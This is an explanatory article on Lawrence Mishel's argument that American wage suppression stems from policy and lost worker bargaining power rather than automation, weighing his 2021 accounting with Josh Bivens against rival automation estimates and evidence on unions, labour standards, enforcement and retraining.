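# Lawrence Mishel on worker power as the response to automation and AI

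## The wage accounting behind Mishel's prescriptions

Lawrence Mishel is an American labor economist who studies why most workers' pay has grown so slowly since the late 1970s. He joined the Economic Policy Institute (EPI), a research organization in Washington, as research director in 1987, served as its president from 2002 to 2017 and then became a distinguished fellow there. Mishel holds that workers facing automation, the use of equipment or software to do work that people did, need bargaining power more than they need retraining or a universal basic income (a regular cash payment to everyone, with no work requirement). He bases this view on the claim that policymakers and employers held American pay down and that automation had little to do with it. In 2021 Mishel and his EPI colleague Josh Bivens tried to quantify that claim.

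### Worker power and wage suppression

Worker power, or bargaining power, is workers' ability, alone or together, to get better pay and conditions from an employer. It comes from exit, the option of leaving for another job, and voice, the ability to press for change in the current one, for example through a union or a lawsuit. A contract that bars an employee from joining a competitor weakens exit, and one that forces every grievance into private arbitration weakens voice.

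In *Identifying the Policy Levers Generating Wage Suppression and Wage Inequality*, their 2021 report for the Economic Policy Institute, Mishel and Bivens treat employers' power over wages as a constant of modern labor markets. Studies they cite suggest that employers can pay 20% to 50% less than they would have to under full competition for workers. They argue that the checks on this power weakened after 1979, as unemployment ran higher, unions shrank and inflation reduced the value of the minimum wage.

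Mishel and Bivens write of wage "suppression" because "stagnation" suggests that slow wage growth merely happened. They argue that policymakers and employers caused it deliberately, including by omission, as when Congress failed to raise the minimum wage in line with prices. Their numbers cannot establish intent, because an estimate of how much union decline lowered pay does not show anyone's motives. Their most direct evidence of intent concerns the Federal Reserve under Paul Volcker, its chair from 1979 to 1987. According to a history they quote, Volcker considered tight monetary policy a suitable way to make unions accept lower wage settlements. They leave most of the remaining political history to other writers.

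### The gap and its parts

Between 1979 and 2017, net productivity in the United States (output per hour of work, after subtracting depreciation) rose 56.0%, while the median worker's hourly wages and benefits rose 13.0%. Mishel and Bivens set out to explain this productivity–pay gap of 43.0 percentage points. They adjust both series for inflation with the same consumer price index. With a separate index for output, the gap would be about 55 points, but the extra 12 come from how statisticians measure prices and have little to do with how the economy divided its income.

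Part of the money missing from typical workers' pay went to the highest earners. Annual wages of the top 1% rose 160% between 1979 and 2019, compared with 26% for the bottom 90%. Another part went to owners of capital. Workers' share of corporate income fell from 82.4% in 2000 to 75.5% in 2016. Typical workers' losses also differed by race. The median Black worker's hourly wage rose 5.3% between 1979 and 2019, while the median white worker's rose 20.0%.

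Mishel and Bivens then took estimates of separate causes, mostly from other economists' research, and added them up.

| Factor | Effect on median pay, 1979–2017 (points) | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Excess unemployment | 10.0 | Average unemployment of 6.3%, against a benchmark of 5.5% |
| Lost collective bargaining | 7.9 | Model of union decline, including its effect on nonunion pay |
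| Globalization | 5.6 | Trade with low-wage countries |
| Other measured factors | 9.2 | Five smaller estimates |
| Automation | 0 | Evidence for 1995–2017 only |
| Unexplained | 10.3 | Remainder |
| Total gap | 43.0 | |

The 5.5% benchmark is their cautious figure for full employment, the lowest unemployment rate a country can sustain without rising inflation. In collective bargaining, a union negotiates pay and conditions with an employer on the workers' behalf. The five smaller estimates cover large buyers that squeeze their suppliers (3.4 points), agreements not to work for a competitor (2.25), contracting out work that firms once did themselves (2.25), misclassifying employees as independent contractors (1.0) and weaker overtime rules for salaried staff (0.3).

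The median worker's hourly pay rose from $20.48 in 1979 to $23.15 in 2017, after inflation. Mishel and Bivens calculate that it would have reached $33.10 had it kept pace with productivity, but that figure is slightly too high. Growth of 56.0% from $20.48 gives $31.95. The $33.10 figure results from adding 43% to the 2017 wage, although the 43-point gap is measured relative to 1979 pay. The actual shortfall is about 38% of the median worker's 2017 pay. This correction helps their case, because the estimates of the separate factors are roughly percentages of recent pay and so together account for about 86% of the smaller shortfall, rather than the 76% Mishel and Bivens report.

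### How automation came to count for zero

The zero is an answer to the skills-gap explanation, the view that wages diverged because technology raised demand for educated workers faster than their number grew. Lawrence Katz and Kevin Murphy set it out in 1992, and Claudia Goldin and Katz extended it in their 2008 book *The Race between Education and Technology*. Their model treats the college premium, the percentage by which graduates out-earn otherwise similar high school graduates, as a price that supply and demand determine:

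growth in the premium = (growth in relative demand for graduates − growth in their relative supply) ÷ σ

Here σ stands for how easily employers can substitute one kind of worker for the other. Economists observe the premium and the supply of graduates, infer demand from them, and treat its growth as evidence of automation. In this model, automation widens pay gaps only when it raises demand for graduates faster than schooling raises their supply. American firms automated throughout the 1950s and 1960s without any rise in wage inequality.

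Mishel and Bivens make their case against this view in the Economic Policy Institute's *The failure of automation and skill gaps to explain wage suppression*, originally an appendix to the 2021 report. They start from a 2020 finding by David Autor, Goldin and Katz, three leading proponents of the skills-gap explanation, that relative demand for graduates grew 45.8% more slowly in 1999–2017 than in 1979–1999. The supply of graduates also grew slowly, yet growth in the college premium fell from 1.00 log points a year before 2000 (a log point is roughly one percent) to 0.13 a year from 2000 to 2019. Over the same two periods, growth in the wage gap between the 95th percentile of earners and the median rose from 0.76 log points a year to 1.00. Mishel and Bivens conclude that slowing growth in demand for graduates cannot explain why this gap widened faster.

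Other wage patterns also count against the skills-gap explanation. If it were right, median workers should have pulled further ahead of workers at the 10th percentile, who have less schooling, but that gap stopped growing after 1987. Roughly 60% of the rise in wage inequality took place among people with the same level of education. ITIF (2021), a think tank that promotes technological innovation, rejects the skills-gap explanation on much the same evidence, so the objection does not depend on sympathy for unions.

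Proponents of the technology account had meanwhile developed a second version, job polarization, in which computers replace routine middle-wage work and employment grows in high- and low-wage jobs. Mishel, Heidi Shierholz and John Schmitt tested it in 2013. They found no relationship between an occupation's change in employment share and its change in relative pay in the 1980s, 1990s or 2000s. Autor later acknowledged that the polarization of employment had faded by 1999.

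Mishel drew the policy conclusion in a solo paper, *How automation and skill gaps fail to explain wage suppression* (2022). He argues that employers gained power over both white-collar and blue-collar workers. In his account, dominant firms hurt workers mainly by squeezing suppliers, which then cut their own workers' pay, and much less by raising consumer prices. He wants a better balance of power in the labor market and doubts that more perfect competition would bring it about.

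### Where the accounting is weak

The evidence on demand for graduates does not show that automation had zero effect. That demand kept growing after 1999, at a little over half its earlier pace. The slowdown is a good reason to doubt that automation made inequality in the upper half of the wage scale grow faster, but it does not measure automation's effect on the median worker's pay. Mishel and Bivens object that unions, trade and the minimum wage all move the college premium, so nobody can deduce automation's effect from the premium and the supply of graduates. This objection is in some tension with their reliance on the slowdown, which is deduced in that way. They could answer that they are testing the theory on its own terms. That is a fair way to refute it, but it leaves them without their own estimate. Autor, Goldin and Katz also caution that a model with only two kinds of worker may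 not capture the effects of robots and artificial intelligence well.

A bigger problem is that Mishel and Bivens enter zero for automation over the whole of 1979–2017 in their summary table, though their detailed table gives no estimate for 1979–1995 and a zero only for 1995–2017. The skills-gap explanation looks strongest in the early years, since the college premium rose 17.5 log points in 1979–1995 and only 6.4 in the next 24 years. Much of the productivity–pay gap also dates from then. In the report's longer series, which covers production and nonsupervisory workers and uses separate price indexes for output and pay, the gap had reached 26 points by 1995, out of 57 in 2017. Mishel and Bivens say they remain skeptical that automation mattered in those years, and Mishel also calls the technology stories weak for the 1980s and 1990s in *Wages and Inequality*, an undated abstract. But that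 is a judgment about earlier research, so the accurate entry for the years before 1995 would have been "no estimate".

The total is rough. The globalization figure covers workers without a four-year degree, while the figure for large buyers uses data from publicly owned nonfinancial companies that end in 2014. For contracted-out work, Mishel and Bivens multiply an assumed shift of 15% of jobs by a pay cut of 15%, and they call the result speculative. Some of the causes also overlap. About 40% of the union decline between 1979 and 2017 happened in 1979–1984, a period of deep recession that also contributes to the estimate for excess unemployment. Mishel and Bivens acknowledge that interactions between causes are hard to account for and that the estimates for large buyers and contracting-out probably count some losses twice. They expect the factors they could not measure to offset this double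 counting. They also suspect that the combined effect exceeds the sum of the parts, because workers lost exit (the option of leaving for a better job) and voice (a say at work) at the same time.

The largest row, excess unemployment, also depends heavily on one assumption. If full employment is defined as 5.0% unemployment instead of 5.5%, the part of the gap attributed to excess unemployment rises from 10.0 points to 18.3, and the measured factors explain nearly all of the gap. With the more cautious 5.5% benchmark, 10.3 points remain unexplained. Mishel and Bivens attribute them to policies and practices they could not measure, including wage theft, racial discrimination and industry deregulation. The accounting does not rule out technology as part of that remainder, especially before 1995.

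### Acemoglu and Restrepo's rival estimate

Daron Acemoglu of MIT and Pascual Restrepo, now at Yale, see automation as the main cause of the rise in U.S. wage inequality. In "Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality", published in *Econometrica* in October 2022, they treat production as a set of tasks, some of which automation moves from people to machines, instead of simply dividing workers into graduates and everyone else. Dizikes (2022), in *Study*, opens with self-checkout. The kiosk does not bag groceries better than a clerk did, and Acemoglu expects it to change productivity very little, but it makes bagging cheaper for the store.

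Acemoglu and Restrepo divided American workers into 500 groups by education, age, sex, race and whether they were born in the US. For each group they calculated task displacement, their measure of how much of the group's work automation took over between 1980 and 2016. Displacement is high for groups that initially earned much of their pay from routine jobs in industries where labor's share of income later fell. They then compared displacement with each group's change in wages and found that it accounts for 50% to 70% of the changes in the US wage structure over the period. The relationship holds when they control for union decline and firms' market power.

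This percentage cannot directly replace the zero in Mishel and Bivens's table, because it is a share of the wage changes *between* groups, while the table divides up the gap between average productivity and median pay. Comparing groups misses anything that lowers everyone's pay alike, such as a general shift of income from workers to owners, and it misses the growing spread of wages within each group. Still, an effect of exactly zero is hard to reconcile with this percentage. Most American workers have no four-year degree, and the fall in their pay relative to graduates' pay is part of the reason median pay fell behind productivity.

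A defender of Mishel could object that labor's share of an industry's income also falls when employers gain power, so some apparent task displacement is really wage suppression. Acemoglu and Restrepo anticipated this objection and repeated the analysis using only the part of the fall predicted by the adoption of robots, specialized machinery and software. Displacement still mattered. But firms decide when to adopt such equipment, and labor's bargaining power often influences the pace of automation, according to SciTechDaily's article on the study.

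The 2021 accounting came out before *Econometrica* published the study and does not address it. Mishel's closest reply concerns an earlier paper on industrial robots by the same two economists. In a 2017 press release from the Economic Policy Institute, he and Bivens criticized the media coverage of that paper, and Mishel blamed policy decisions for the labor market's problems. Another, later paper from the institute traces the dispute to the question of how much power employers have over pay. Policy and institutions have wide scope to shape inequality if employers have a great deal of this power, but technology becomes the main explanation if they have little.

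Acemoglu and Restrepo's newer paper, "Automation and Rent Dissipation", in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, brings the two sides closer. Some workers earn more than they could elsewhere, and economists call this premium a rent. Firms have a reason to automate these workers' jobs even if the machine is hardly more productive, because they no longer have to pay the premium. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute 52% of the growth in inequality between groups since 1980 to automation, and about a fifth of that to the loss of these premiums. According to MIT Economics' *Study*, this targeting of better-paid workers was inefficient enough to cancel 60% to 90% of the productivity gains from automation. Employers can use this kind of automation to hold wages down, which is close to what Mishel means by suppression. But it also puts workers who have won a premium at the greatest risk of replacement,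 which complicates a program that aims to win premiums for many more of them.

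## Full employment, unions, labor standards and enforcement

Mishel's remedies correspond to the causes that he and Bivens identified. Mishel (2020), in *Rebuilding Worker Power*, calls for low unemployment, stronger collective bargaining, adequate labor standards (legal minimums for work, such as the minimum wage and overtime pay) and effective enforcement. The Economic Policy Institute's *The Agenda to Raise America's Pay*, an eleven-point list last updated in 2016, contains much the same program and also covers immigration, trade and taxes on the highest incomes. The evidence behind the remedies is uneven. For example, several independent studies support the estimate for unions, but Mishel and Bivens have no estimate of what weak enforcement cost the median worker.

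### Full employment

Low unemployment makes it easier for workers to leave a job for a better one. A worker who can easily find another job can ask for a raise and quit if the employer refuses. Employers who struggle to fill vacancies may also raise pay before anyone asks.

In their 2021 report for the Economic Policy Institute, Mishel and Bivens draw on research by Bivens and Ben Zipperer into how wages respond to unemployment. When unemployment falls by one percentage point, the median worker's real wage grows 0.4 to 0.9 points faster each year. The effect is larger at the 10th percentile (0.5 to 1.5 points) and smaller at the 90th (0.3 to 0.5). Mishel and Bivens use the low end of the range for the median. Unemployment averaged 6.3% between 1979 and 2017, which is 0.8 points above their benchmark of 5.5%, so the sum is roughly:

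0.8 points of excess unemployment × 0.4 points of wage growth a year × 38 years = 12.2%

Mishel and Bivens then cut the result to 10.0%, because unemployment had a weaker link to wage growth after 2008. They suspect this cut is too large. Employers rarely reduce wages in dollar terms, even in a slump, so wages fell less in 2008–2014 than such high unemployment would normally cause. About a quarter of the 10.0% comes from the long period of high unemployment after the Great Recession, which they blame mainly on spending cuts by Congress and the states.

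Much of the estimate's size comes from multiplying by 38, which assumes that lower unemployment would have added to real pay every year for almost four decades, without prices catching up. The cautious choice of 0.4 reduces the risk of exaggerating the yearly effect, but it doesn't account for the possibility that the effect fades.

In its agenda, the institute asks the Federal Reserve not to slow the economy until wages, before adjusting for inflation, are growing comfortably faster than 3.5% a year. That is the sum of 1.5% productivity growth and the Fed's 2% inflation target, so wages could grow at that pace without pushing inflation above the target. The institute also proposes at least a decade of public investment, and job programs for areas where unemployment stays high even when the national economy is healthy.

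Critics of such a policy worry about inflation. Nobody knows in advance how far unemployment can fall before inflation rises, and a central bank that waits too long may need a recession to bring it back down. Mishel and Bivens accept that wage growth can feed into prices, but they argue that the Fed has given this risk too much weight since 1979. They note that between 1949 and 1979 unemployment averaged about half a percentage point below estimates of the rate consistent with stable inflation. But that period ended in the high inflation of the 1970s, which also supports their critics' case. In The Hill's *Wage suppression — not stagnation — is costing workers $10 an hour*, Mishel and Nick Hanauer, a venture capitalist who helped fund the 2021 report, reply that excess unemployment is a choice however seriously one takes inflation, which may be true but does not show that the choice was wrong.

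The years after 2020 were a better test. Unemployment fell quickly after the pandemic, and inflation reached 9.0% in June 2022. In *The Unexpected Compression*, Autor, Dube and McGrew (2023) compared states where employers had more or less trouble finding workers. Where the labor market was tighter by one standard deviation (a typical difference between states), prices rose about 1.6 percentage points faster a year. Wages rose 3.4 points faster overall and 6.0 points faster in the lowest-paid quarter of the workforce, so low-paid workers came out well ahead. After adjusting for regional prices, Autor and colleagues estimate that real wages at the 10th percentile rose 7.2% between January 2020 and June 2023, while those at the 90th fell 0.5%.

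They also found that these gains came from changing employers. Among workers under 40 without a college education, real wage growth improved only for those who switched, while those who stayed did worse than before the pandemic. This fits Mishel's account of why low unemployment matters, though it suggests that workers gained more by leaving than by demanding raises from their current employers.

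The study does not settle the argument about inflation, because a comparison between states cannot detect price increases that a tight national labor market caused everywhere at once. The 1.6 points is therefore not the full effect on inflation. According to Dube, in *Inflation inequality meets wage compression*, real wages rose about 15% at the 10th percentile between 2019 and 2024, but only 6% at the median and 7% at the 90th percentile. Full employment clearly helped the lowest-paid workers, but median pay, which Mishel and Bivens set out to explain, grew no faster than the pay of high earners.

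Dube finds in *The Wage Compression that Persisted* that low-paid workers had kept most of their relative wage gains as of November 2025, although their real wages grew little that year. He expects these gains to be the most vulnerable if unemployment rises and hiring slows.

In a 2017 paper on robots, Mishel and Bivens argued that government policy can largely prevent automation from raising overall unemployment. Critics on the left objected that this assumes a government willing to act. The economist Hans Neisser pointed out in 1942 that theory alone cannot predict whether investment will create jobs as fast as machines eliminate them. If it does not, someone has to pay to employ people, and workers who lack bargaining power usually lack political power too. Mishel answers that policy caused the problem and can reverse it. The record since 2008 gives some support to both sides, because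 Congress cut spending early in the recovery from one recession and spent heavily to recover from the next.

### Unions

An employee who demands a raise alone risks being the only one to leave, while a union can threaten to stop all work. Union contracts also usually set pay by the job, which narrows differences between people who do the same work. Unions affect pay even at firms they have not organized, because some employers match union wages to discourage their staff from joining, though that pressure weakens as unions shrink.

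Fortin, Lemieux and Lloyd (2021), in *Labor Market Institutions and the Distribution of Wages*, estimated how union decline affected wages from 1979 to 2017, both directly and by reducing the pressure on nonunion employers. Including the effect on nonunion employers doubled the contribution of union decline to men's wage inequality. They estimated that union decline explains 37.3% of the growth in the gap between men at the 90th percentile and men at the median, but only 13.0% of the growth in the same gap for women. Union decline affected men more because 31.5% of them belonged to unions in 1979, compared with 18.8% of women. Mishel and Bivens used an unpublished analysis by Lemieux, based on the same model, to calculate that without union decline the median wage would have been 7.9% higher overall and 11.6% higher for men.

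These estimates matter for Mishel's argument about technology only if something other than technology weakened the unions. If machines and imports eliminated union jobs, the 7.9% is partly an effect of automation. In a 2020 report for the Economic Policy Institute, Mishel, Lynn Rhinehart and Lane Windham found that the loss of manufacturing jobs, the main route by which automation and globalization would have reduced membership, accounts for perhaps 15–20% of union decline. Union coverage also fell steeply in construction, supermarkets, hotels and other industries with little exposure to foreign competition. Brookings' *The Shift in Private Sector Union Participation* supports their main point, finding that private-sector membership fell mostly *within* industries and states and that changes in the mix of industries played a smaller part.

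This is good evidence against the idea that unions declined simply because factories closed, but weaker evidence that technology and trade played almost no role, because a threat can weaken a union without eliminating any jobs. Mishel and Bivens themselves list threats to close or relocate a workplace among the tactics employers used against organizing drives, and these threats are more credible when production is easy to move.

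Mishel and his co-authors blame the decline of unions mostly on employers and on the labor law that failed to restrain them. At least 1% of workers took part in a private-sector union election each year in the 1950s and 1960s, but only 0.1% did by the early 2000s. A study of elections held in 2016 and 2017 found that employers were charged with breaking federal law in 41.5% of campaigns and with illegally firing a worker for union activity in one in five. These charges are not findings of guilt, but they suggest that organizing carries risks. The share of nonunion workers who said they would vote for a union rose from about a third in 1977 and 1995 to 48% in 2017.

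The institute's agenda would therefore make it easier to form a union, raise penalties for employers who break labor law, and reverse the spread of "right-to-work" laws, which let employees benefit from a union contract without paying toward its cost. Any recovery in union coverage would start from a low level. Mishel's *The enormous impact of eroded collective bargaining on wages* reports that union contracts covered 27.0% of workers in 1979 and 11.6% in 2019. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union Members* (2026) reports that unions represented 11.2% of workers, or 16.5 million people, in 2025, though the government shutdown prevented the bureau from collecting data for October. In the private sector, where automation decisions depend most directly on profit, coverage was 6.8%, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Union membership rose in 2025*. The institute also calculates that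 more than 50 million nonunion workers would join a union if they could, though many of them might vote differently once their employer began to campaign against the union.

### Labor standards

Labor standards give workers a minimum they do not have to bargain for. They matter most to people with few other options, but each standard reaches a different group. The table compares Mishel and Bivens's estimates for a low-paid worker and the median worker.

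| Cause | Loss at the 10th percentile, 1979–2017 (%) | Loss at the median, 1979–2017 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Excess unemployment | 11.6 | 10.0 |
| Union decline | No estimate | 7.9 |
| Lower minimum wage | 16.7 | 0 |
| Weaker overtime rules | 0 | 0.3 |
| Misclassification | No estimate | 1.0 |
| Noncompete agreements | Little or none | 2.25 |

The minimum wage is the largest factor at the bottom of the wage distribution but has no effect in the middle, so raising it would help low-paid workers a great deal but do almost nothing to close the productivity–pay gap as Mishel and Bivens define it. Almost all of the damage at the bottom occurred between 1979 and 1988, when inflation eroded a minimum that Congress had left unchanged for most of the decade. By 2019 the federal minimum of $7.25 was worth 25% less than at its 1968 peak, although productivity had doubled.

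The agenda proposed a minimum wage of $12 by 2020, and the 2021 report uses $15 by 2025 as its standard. Mishel and Bivens calculate that $15 would have been 55.1% of the median full-time wage, close to the 52.8% of 1968. Autor and colleagues provide some evidence that state minimum wage laws raise low pay. Between 2015 and 2019, low wages rose faster than the median only in states with a minimum above the federal level. After 2020 they did so in states with and without a higher minimum, so a tight labor market can raise low wages even where the legal minimum is low.

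Opponents of a higher minimum wage usually argue that it destroys jobs. In a fully competitive market, an employer already pays workers what they add to revenue, so a higher legal wage makes some workers unprofitable to employ. If employers pay well below that, as Mishel and Bivens believe, they can absorb an increase and still gain from keeping the worker. The evidence is divided. In 2021 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that a $15 minimum would eliminate 1.4 million jobs. But a 2019 study of 138 state-level increases by Doruk Cengiz, Arindrajit Dube, Attila Lindner and Zipperer found that the number of low-wage jobs barely changed. Their result makes large job losses from moderate increases unlikely. It is less reliable for predicting the effects of a $15 minimum, which would have more than doubled the federal minimum and had its greatest effect in the states with the lowest wages.

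Overtime rules mainly affect salaried employees in the middle of the wage scale. Federal law entitles most workers to one and a half times their normal pay beyond 40 hours a week, but employers can exempt managers and professionals who earn more than a set salary. Because that threshold lagged far behind wages, a store "manager" on a modest salary could spend most of the week stocking shelves and receive no overtime pay. The share of salaried workers whose pay automatically qualified them for overtime fell from 49.6% in 1975 to 9.9% in 2014. The agenda would have raised the threshold from $23,660 to about $51,000, its 1975 value adjusted for inflation. Some employers would cut hours instead of paying more, which Mishel and Bivens count as a benefit because it gives workers more free time. The estimated effect on the median hourly wage is very small either way.

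Employers that misclassify workers avoid the minimum wage, overtime pay and unemployment insurance, and the workers lose the legal right to unionize. Uber acknowledged in its 2019 stock market filing that reclassifying its drivers as employees would add significant costs. Mishel and Bivens assume that the number of misclassified workers rose from 3.4 million in 1984 to 9.0 million and that each loses 15% to 30% of pay. They settle on a 1% loss for the median worker, which they call a ballpark figure.

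Noncompete agreements, which make it harder for workers to leave their jobs, covered between 27.8% and 46.5% of private-sector workers in 2017. Fewer than 10% of workers negotiate over these agreements, and about a third first see theirs after accepting the job. This weakens defenders' argument that employees would not sign unless they got something in return, such as training or higher pay. The best evidence comes from Oregon, where a 2008 ban on noncompetes for low-wage workers raised hourly workers' wages by 2.2% to 3.1%.

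This is stronger support for a ban than for the 2.25% in the table. Mishel and Bivens start from a larger effect of about 4.5%, taken from two groups of occupations with pay near the median. They then assume that noncompetes have become twice as common since 1979. The same method would give a loss of 1.1% to 1.6% if it used the average effect in Oregon.

### Enforcement

A minimum wage does little for workers who cannot make their employers pay it. Wage theft is an employer's failure to pay wages legally due, such as by paying less than the minimum wage, withholding overtime pay or keeping tips. In one survey, 37.1% of unauthorized immigrants had experienced a minimum wage violation, compared with 15.6% of U.S.-born citizens. The same law covered both groups, but unauthorized immigrants risked deportation if they complained. The agenda therefore treats giving them legal status as a wage policy.

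Mishel writes in his 2020 article that wage theft cost low-wage workers more than $50 billion in 2016. The figure is based on a 2008 survey of 4,387 people in low-wage industries in Chicago, Los Angeles and New York. About two-thirds of them had lost pay to a violation in the previous week, and the average loss was 15% of earnings. Researchers at the institute extrapolated a national total of $52 billion from these results. Three large cities may not represent the country, so the total could be well off in either direction. But a separate study of the ten most populous states put the national cost of minimum wage violations alone at more than $15 billion a year. Government agencies and class-action lawsuits recovered $1.1 billion in 2016, about 2% of the $52 billion estimate.

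To deter violations, the agenda includes more enforcement, tougher penalties and an end to forced arbitration. The Labor Department had one wage investigator for every 69,000 workers in 1978, but only one for every 175,000 by 2021. Private lawsuits matter at least as much as inspections. In 2015 and 2016, the ten largest class-action settlements over wages and hours totaled more than everything state and federal agencies recovered. Arbitration agreements, which covered 56.2% of nonunion private-sector employees by 2017, often rule out such lawsuits.

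Enforcement is one of Mishel's main remedies, but he and Bivens enter "n.a." for wage theft in their 2021 table. They had no estimate for middle-wage workers, and nobody measured wage theft in 1979, so they could not tell how much it had grown. For low-wage workers, they suggest a loss of 5% since 1979, assuming that wage theft doubled. The decline in inspections and the spread of arbitration made wage theft less risky for employers, so growth is plausible, but its size is unknown. Wage theft may therefore explain little or much of the growth in inequality. The case for enforcement does not depend on how much wage theft has grown, since recovering unpaid wages would raise workers' incomes either way.

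Federal policy has moved away from Mishel's program since January 2025. President Trump dismissed a member of the National Labor Relations Board, the agency that oversees private-sector union elections and rules on unfair labor practices. For most of that year the board lacked the quorum to decide cases. In March 2025 Trump signed an executive order that removed collective bargaining rights from employees at many federal agencies, on national security grounds. In May the Labor Department told its investigators to stop applying a 2024 rule that had made it harder to treat workers as contractors. In September the Federal Trade Commission stopped defending a national ban on most noncompete agreements, which a court had blocked before it took effect.

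So far this has not reduced the number of workers who report union representation. Among federal employees the share rose from 29.9% in 2024 to 31.1% in 2025, which Heidi Shierholz, president of the Economic Policy Institute, attributes to the administration's attacks on them and their unions. But a household survey may be slow to show the loss of bargaining rights, since employees can remain union members after their agency stops negotiating. *Unions Held the Line in 2025 Membership Numbers*, in the pro-union publication Labor Notes, cautions that the 2025 figures do not yet reflect the full effect of the administration's actions against public workers.

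## Why Mishel ranks retraining and basic income below worker power

People who expect automation to eliminate jobs usually propose retraining, a universal basic income or both. In the Economic Policy Institute's *The zombie robot argument lurches on* (2017), Mishel and Bivens explain why they put worker power first. Their argument has four premises:

- Automation displaces particular workers but has not raised joblessness overall.
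- Displaced workers lack good jobs to move to, more than they lack training.
- The policies that create good jobs are the ones the country needs against slow wage growth anyway.
- Attention is scarce, and the attention people give to robots is lost to those policies.

In their conclusion, Mishel and Bivens have "no quarrel" with people who want to train displaced workers or strengthen the safety net, but they deny that this would be enough. They call basic income utopian and a poor response to recent labor market trends, though in an endnote they describe circumstances in which it might be the only policy left.

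Mishel's doubts about retraining also follow from his account of wages. He blames "Management Disruption not Technological Disruption" for holding pay down. Those who blame technology, and believe nobody can or should stop it, conclude that workers can only acquire more skills.

### The dispute over robots and jobs

Mishel and Bivens were responding to press coverage of *Robots and Jobs*, a working paper by Acemoglu and Restrepo (2017) that compared American commuting zones (local labor markets) between 1990 and 2007. Employment and wages did worse in zones where many people worked in industries adopting robots. Mishel and Bivens accept these local estimates as high quality, but not the national total that Acemoglu and Restrepo derived from them.

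Adding up local job losses overstates the national loss. If a car plant in Michigan installs robots, the lost jobs are in Michigan, but buyers in Texas pay less for cars and spend the savings on other things. That spending creates jobs in zones the study uses for comparison, which widens the gap between zones. Acemoglu and Restrepo tried to correct for this with a model of trade between zones. Mishel and Bivens object that the model assumes full employment in both 1990 and 2007, so changes in total spending cannot affect jobs. It also assumes perfectly competitive labor markets, in which unions and employers' power do not affect pay. They point out that unemployment rose in zones with many robots, which should not happen if wages always adjust until everyone who wants a job has one.

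Mishel and Bivens concede that a more realistic model might show larger losses. Robots could shift income to wealthy owners who save more of it, which would reduce total spending. They would respond with government spending or lower interest rates, since training does nothing about weak demand.

Mishel and Bivens also argue that the national estimate of jobs lost to robots is small even if one accepts it. Acemoglu and Restrepo put the loss at 360,000 to 670,000 jobs over 17 years. The upper figure is about 40,000 a year, or roughly 2% of the country's annual net job growth at the time. Using the same study, Mishel and Bivens calculate that trade with China eliminated four times as many jobs a year as robots did between 1999 and 2007.

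The published version, Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Robots and Jobs* (2020), reports a national loss of about 400,000 jobs, near the bottom of the earlier range. Each additional robot reduces employment by about six workers in its own area but by only 3.3 nationally. Acemoglu and Restrepo urge more caution about the national figure than about the local ones. Their model still assumes that supply and demand balance in every labor market, so the same objection applies.

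Mishel and Bivens are less convincing when they generalize from robots to automation as a whole. The 2017 study found that other investment, such as computers and software, had a neutral or positive effect on employment. Because firms spend far more on this equipment than on robots, Mishel and Bivens conclude that automation broadly defined has been good for workers. In 2020, Acemoglu and Restrepo also found no job losses from such investment, but they argue, more convincingly, that robots take over tasks from people and much other equipment does not. A spreadsheet that helps an accountant work faster is an investment in technology, but it automates the accountant's job only if the firm then needs fewer accountants.

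The wider evidence in the 2017 report has a similar weakness. Productivity growth fell from 3.3% a year in 1995–2002 to 1.3% in 2007–2016, and employment shifted between occupations at about half the pace of 1940–1980. Both facts are evidence against a surge of automation that was transforming the economy, but they are weaker evidence against the spread of automation like self-checkout, which barely raises productivity.

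Later research mostly supports the distinction between displaced workers and overall joblessness. Chung and Lee (2023), in *The Evolving Impact of Robots on Jobs*, found that between 2005 and 2016 robots in the United States first replaced local jobs and later added to them, mainly because of the car industry. Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen (2025), in *Robots and Workers*, used Dutch records from 2009 to 2020 to follow individual employees. Firms that adopted robots employed about 4% more people than similar firms that did not, while employment fell at their competitors. At the adopting firms, wages fell 5.4% for workers whose tasks robots could do and rose 3.4% for the rest. These effects shrink to a 1% loss and a 1.5% gain when workers' pay is compared with their own earlier pay, because the adopters already employed people with higher earning potential. They also cite a German study in which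 new jobs outside manufacturing made up for those lost within it. None of these findings suggests mass unemployment, but new jobs do little for displaced workers if other people get them.

### Whether training leads to good jobs

Mishel bases his view of training on the experience of manufacturing workers. In the press release for the Economic Policy Institute's 2017 report *No evidence that automation leads to joblessness or inequality*, he argues that training will not help displaced workers "unless there are good jobs available".

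Evaluations of large public training programs give Mishel some support. Jacobs (2025), in *AI labor displacement and the limits of worker retraining*, reviews a national randomized evaluation of federal training under the Workforce Investment Act of 1998. One-on-one job counseling raised employment and earnings, but training had no positive effect within 30 months. Another study examined Trade Adjustment Assistance, a program for workers who lost jobs to imports. Four years after their layoffs, participants still earned slightly less than similar nonparticipants, though the study was not randomized and the two groups may have differed in ways the researchers could not observe.

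Programs that train people for particular employers or industries have done much better. Per Scholas, in the Bronx, teaches a 15-week information technology course that local employers help design. Year Up gives young adults six months of training and a six-month internship. It costs about $28,290 per participant, and employers pay 59% of that. The table shows results from randomized trials. WorkAdvance was a trial at four sites, including Per Scholas.

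| Program | Field | Effect on annual earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Per Scholas | Information technology | 14–15% higher in years 7–8, no significant gain in years 9–10 |
| Year Up | Information technology and finance | 30% higher in year 7 |
| Project QUEST | Health care | 15–20% higher in years 9–14 |
| Three other WorkAdvance sites | Several, including manufacturing | No significant long-run gain on average |

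Arnold Ventures' *Evidence Summary for Per Scholas Employment/Training Program for Low-Income Workers* puts the total gain at about $42,000 per person over ten years, for a program that costs about $8,000. The philanthropy, which funded the long-term follow-up, also reports large gains for a San Antonio program in *Project QUEST*. Its review of Year Up found that the gains held in nearly all of the eight cities and showed no sign of fading. Good training can clearly raise earnings for a long time, but it is hard to reproduce. MDRC, which evaluated WorkAdvance, found a long-run rise in average earnings only at Per Scholas, although all four sites followed the same model.

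These results are compatible with Mishel and Bivens's claim that displaced workers struggle to find training "that leads to a good job". Involving employers is a way to make sure there is a job at the end. The trials also provide little evidence about retraining a 50-year-old whose occupation has disappeared, because the programs mostly enrolled low-income applicants and screened them for motivation or ability.

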